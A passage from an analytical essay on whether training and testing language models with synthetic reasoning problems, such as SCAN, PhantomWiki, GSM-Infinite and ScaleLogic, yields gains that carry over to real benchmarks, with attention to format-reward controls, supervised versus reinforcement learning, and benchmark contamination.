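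A translation counted as correct if it contained both the expected noun and the expected adjective. The standard Transformer often dropped the adjective or replaced it with a synonym that kept the familiar word order. For instance, it translated "good solution" as "solution adéquate" because it had seen "solution" only before an adjective. The measure counts this as wrong, though a reader would probably accept it. Modifying the Transformer raised its score on this measure from 64% to 73%, but raised its BLEU score only from 40.86 to 41.43.

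The French result gives some support to people who put experimental control first. A weakness that researchers found in SCAN, a language of 13 words, also occurs in translations of parliamentary debates, and a change made for SCAN reduced it. But the gain was largest when researchers withheld combinations or had little data, and it disappeared under ordinary conditions.

The other versions are stronger evidence for the value of realistic tests. The fixed-window version did ten times better than the standard Transformer on "jump" but worse at translating in every direction between English and Nepali or Sinhala. Choosing a design by its SCAN score alone could easily have produced a worse translator. Chaabouni and colleagues avoided this by first using a realistic test, German-to-English translation, to pick the version that had lost nothing on it.

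Pretraining on real data can also improve scores on synthetic tests. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that a model pretrained only to translate German into French scored 83.4% on COGS, compared with 62.7% for the same design without pretraining. A T5-sized model pretrained mostly on computer code scored 82.6%, compared with 32.3% without pretraining. Pretraining on protein sequences lowered the score to 16.1%, although that model also had to learn its word representations from scratch. So whatever COGS shares with real data isn't specific to English, though some kinds of sequence lack it.

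### Training on fictional questions

More recent studies leave the design alone and train existing models on a generator's output. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this with four small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards based only on the final answer, and 10,000 questions from each of four generators:

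- PhantomWiki invents a community of 25 people, writes an article about each, and asks questions such as who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching.
- GSM-Infinite writes school word problems of any length.
- A family generator asks how two people are related.
- A knights-and-knaves generator asks who is lying and who is telling the truth.

They then tested the models on five benchmarks that require combining facts from several passages, mostly taken from Wikipedia. To answer one HotpotQA question, the model must work out which ward a Japanese electronics chain is named after, then which towns merged into that ward. The prompt includes the passages the model needs and some irrelevant ones.

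Training on data from each of the four generators improved the small models on all five benchmarks. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained the most. After training on PhantomWiki, its F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, were 56% to 131% higher in relative terms.

The training questions contained no real facts, so the models can't have learned the benchmark answers from them. Training could still have made the models better at recalling what they already knew from Wikipedia. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models also improved on CofCA, one of the five benchmarks, which uses questions rewritten so that memorized facts would no longer help.

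Another control rewarded models for putting an answer between the required tags, whether or not it was right. This alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on HotpotQA from 0.02 to 0.43. Without the control, this would have looked like a large gain in reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B rose only from 0.36 to 0.38 with this reward, but reached 0.48 when it was trained on GSM-Infinite and rewarded for correct answers.

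Kabra and colleagues overstate the result for the larger Qwen3-1.7B when they conclude that all of the gain in the Qwen3 models comes from learning to combine facts. Its HotpotQA score rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with the format reward alone and to 0.67 with rewards for correct answers. Both scores in the format comparison have a standard error of about 0.02, so formatting may account for most of the full gain or very little of it.

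They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions from GSM-Infinite.

| Model | Training on GSM-Infinite | GSM-Infinite accuracy | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Supervised | 77.4% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supervised | 77.4% | 0.58 |
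| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 0.67 |

Supervised training raised the larger model's score on synthetic tasks by 64 points but slightly lowered its score on real ones. For the smaller model, the method that scored higher on synthetic tasks did worse on real ones. Whether a gain carries over therefore depends on how the model achieved it, which the synthetic score doesn't show.

Kabra and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning contained more of the correct intermediate answers as training went on. This is some evidence of better reasoning, but text that mentions more names is also more likely to include the right one by chance.

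Training on fictional questions helped less than training on real ones, especially when the real questions came from the same benchmark as the test. Two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, improved less consistently, although the researchers had to use worse training settings for them because memory was limited.

### ScaleLogic and richer logic

If training on artificial problems helps, some kinds may help more than others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, built a generator called ScaleLogic to test this. Each problem gives a list of facts and rules with four possible conclusions, and the model has to pick the one that follows. The generator builds a proof of each conclusion, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or reversing one statement. The problems use invented words, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

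The researcher can separately set the depth of the proof and the kind of logic, which Wang and colleagues call expressiveness. The simplest problems use only "if–then" rules, and higher levels add "and", "not", "or" and "for all", in that order. A problem at the highest level might state that anyone who is a dax is a wug or a fep, that Alice is a dax, and that Alice isn't a fep. It follows that Alice is a wug.

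They trained Qwen3-4B, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, until it got 90% of new problems right. The number of training steps *T* grew with the depth *D* according to a power law:

$$T \propto D^{\gamma}$$

The training needed grew as a power of depth, with an exponent γ of 1.05 for "if–then" rules and 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubles the training needed in the simplest case and multiplies it by about six in the richest.

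Before training on logic, the model averaged 49.4% on eight mathematics and science benchmarks. Training on the simplest logic raised this to about 52%, where it levelled off. Training on the richest logic raised it to 60.1%, a gain of 10.66 points, and scores were still rising when training ended.

The richest setting also involved the most training, so Wang and colleagues made two further comparisons. When they matched the problems by depth, the gain was 0.49 points for the simplest logic and 8.10 for the richest. This doesn't separate the effect of the logic from the effect of training, because simple problems of that depth took 12 training steps to master, while the formula gives roughly 280 for the rich ones. When they compared the models at about 100 steps each, the gain was 2.32 points for the simplest logic and 6.33 for the richest, which is better evidence that the content of the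 problems matters.

Their other controls kept the problems and the amount of training the same but changed what the model learned from. All used the richest logic at depth 8.

| Training | ScaleLogic problems | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Random rewards | 32.2% | 48.1% |
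| Supervised, on worked proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

Training with format-only or random rewards did not improve scores on the real tasks, even though the model spent just as many steps on the same problems. This rules out formatting and extra training alone as explanations for the gains.

Supervised training gave the best result on ScaleLogic but halved the model's average score on the real benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to severe specialisation and forgetting. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, the supervised model scored 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. That may explain part of the drop, and the model's scores probably understate what it could still work out.

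### Better reasoning, or just more of it?

None of these controls rules out the possibility that the gains came from longer answers. When Wang and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the average response grew from 1,700 tokens to 5,600. With format-only and random rewards, responses got shorter. So the only run that improved on real benchmarks was also the only reinforcement-learning run that made responses longer.

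Longer reasoning can have a large effect without further training. On *Game2Real-Bench*, a test of visual reasoning, switching on GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mode raised its score from 28.3% to 69.8% (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues don't report how the trained Qwen3-4B compares with the original in reasoning mode, which would show how much ScaleLogic adds beyond longer reasoning.

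The extra text may be useful, since checking for missed cases takes more words and helps in both logic puzzles and mathematics. One problem asks for how many integers *k* from −500 to 500 the equation log(*kx*) = 2 log(*x* + 2) has exactly one solution. The original model's solution covered only the case where the resulting quadratic has a single root, and gave 2 as the answer. The trained model's solution also covered the case where the quadratic has two roots but the logarithms allow only one of them. Every negative *k* qualifies, as does 8, so the answer is 501. The trained model got this right in seven of eight attempts, and the original model never did.

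*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes training Qwen3-1.7B to reason without writing out its steps, using synthetic problems that gradually got harder. The model did better on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks than a version trained without the gradual increase, and none of its three losses was statistically significant. Longer answers can't explain the gains, because the model doesn't write out its reasoning. However, several of the benchmarks with significant gains, such as ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, are themselves made up of generated logic problems, so the study is only a partial test of whether gains carry over to real tasks.

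The gains could also come from abilities the model already had. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one subject at a time. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by 24.2 points, and training on mathematics raised it by 25.7. The starting scores varied by about five points between runs of the same model, so the two gains are practically equal.

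Training on mathematics raised the knights-and-knaves score only from 21% to 30%, while training on the puzzles raised it to 98%. If both tasks drew on one shared skill, mathematics training should have helped more. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data already included a lot of mathematics, so almost any reinforcement learning would bring out its mathematical ability. They ran no format-only control, and a base model not trained to follow instructions may gain a good deal from formatting alone.

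Two other results also suggest that the gains come from something general. When Wang and colleagues trained their model on a different type of logic puzzle for about as long, its average rose by 4.7 points, about three-quarters of the gain from ScaleLogic. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), which introduces a library of generators for training, a model trained on games did poorly on the games but improved by 21.8% on algebra. Skill at games is unlikely to explain that improvement.

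A general effect can still be valuable. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on constraint puzzles after pretraining, with no mathematics. The share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This figure should have changed much less if training had only made the model more consistent at what it could already do. But the gain could come from a general habit that helps in many subjects, such as checking one's work, so it doesn't show that puzzle scores measure mathematical knowledge.

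### When gains don't carry over

Skills sometimes fail to transfer even between similar artificial tasks. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained models on picture puzzles, such as jigsaws and working out how far an image has been rotated. Training on one type of puzzle improved performance on that type but not on the others, where it could even fall below the original model's. Mixing the types helped, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which skills would transfer. Further training can also undo earlier gains. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model that had trained on mathematics lost four points on MATH500 after training on puzzles.

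*Reasoning Core* (2026) compares four collections of generated problems with the same amount of further training on ordinary data. Each collection improved reasoning in at least some settings, but their ranking depended on the model and the length of training. The researchers also picked the 50 generators from one library that seemed most useful on a development benchmark. This selection helped on one logic test but did worse than the full library on most other measures.

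Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, compared synthetic and real training data for long documents. They trained two models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and varied how realistic the synthetic texts were. The most realistic used real names and paragraphs written by a language model, while the least realistic were lists of meaningless codes. The table shows Llama 3 8B's F1 scores on real test questions.

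| Training data | Finding one fact | Linking three facts | Citing two documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Codes only | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Most realistic synthetic | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Best synthetic | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

On two of the tasks, training on the best synthetic data worked almost as well as training on real data. On the simplest task, finding one fact, the best synthetic data hardly helped, and training on the most realistic version was worse than no training. The best data for that task replaced real names with codes, possibly because a model can answer questions about real people from memory and so learns less about searching the text.

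Zhao and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of training affected retrieval heads, the parts of the attention mechanism that pick out relevant information from earlier text. Synthetic training largely strengthened the same heads as real training, and the more closely the heads matched, the better the model did on real questions. Copying the activity of the shared heads from a successful model into a weaker one could improve the weaker one. This is more direct evidence of a shared skill than a rise in scores. But the same heads worked less well after synthetic training than after real training, so Zhao and colleagues consider them necessary but not sufficient.

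### Games and real pictures

The visual benchmark Game2Real-Bench allows correlation and transfer to be compared in one study. It pairs 1,000 generated questions about 18 toy games with 400 questions about real images and videos that require similar reasoning, such as tracking how a scene changes. Across 25 models, scores on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.935.

Much of this agreement reflects the wide range of ability among the models, and it is weaker among the strongest models. On average across the benchmark's four types of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 15 points on the games but trails it by about two on the real tasks.

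Liu and colleagues then tested whether a solved game would help models answer a real question. They gave four models a prompt containing one solved game, with its answer but no explanation. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on questions about constraints, fell by 4.9 points on questions about fine visual detail, and fell by 1.3 points overall. A very high correlation is therefore possible even when an example gives no average benefit. This was a weak test of transfer, because they chose the games at random and didn't train the models on them.

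### Using one generator to train and to test

Researchers built PhantomWiki, GSM-Infinite and the knights-and-knaves puzzles to test models. Kabra and colleagues showed that these generators are also useful for training, but a generator is no longer a fair test of a model trained on its output.

Scores on a synthetic benchmark can mislead when one of the models being compared has been trained on it. Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen3-0.6B on both GSM-Infinite and HotpotQA. After reinforcement learning on GSM-Infinite, the smaller model scored 64.5% on that benchmark, compared with 13.5% for the untrained larger model, but it was still behind on HotpotQA, at 0.48 against 0.59. The training improved the smaller model, but it also made GSM-Infinite useless for deciding which of the two was better at answering questions about real text.

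ScaleLogic has the same problem. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on it answered 40% of the questions correctly at depth 28. Wang and colleagues also tested six much stronger models without this training, and only Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times larger, matched that score. Their matching scores do not mean that the two models are equally good at reasoning.

Generating new items doesn't solve this, because every test item in these studies was already new. Harder settings help a little, because they can still reveal a trained model's limits. The ScaleLogic models trained on the deepest problems fell to chance accuracy at about three times their training depth. But comparing them with models that weren't trained on the generator's problems would still be unfair.

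Keeping some generators only for testing is safer. *Reasoning Core* made sure that none of its generators reproduced the tasks in its development benchmark, and it reserved a separate group of tasks for the final test. This works when the same people control the training and the test. Someone evaluating a commercial model usually can't find out which public generators its developer used in training. Kabra and colleagues note that the Qwen3 and Phi models they started from had already been trained extensively on synthetic reasoning data.
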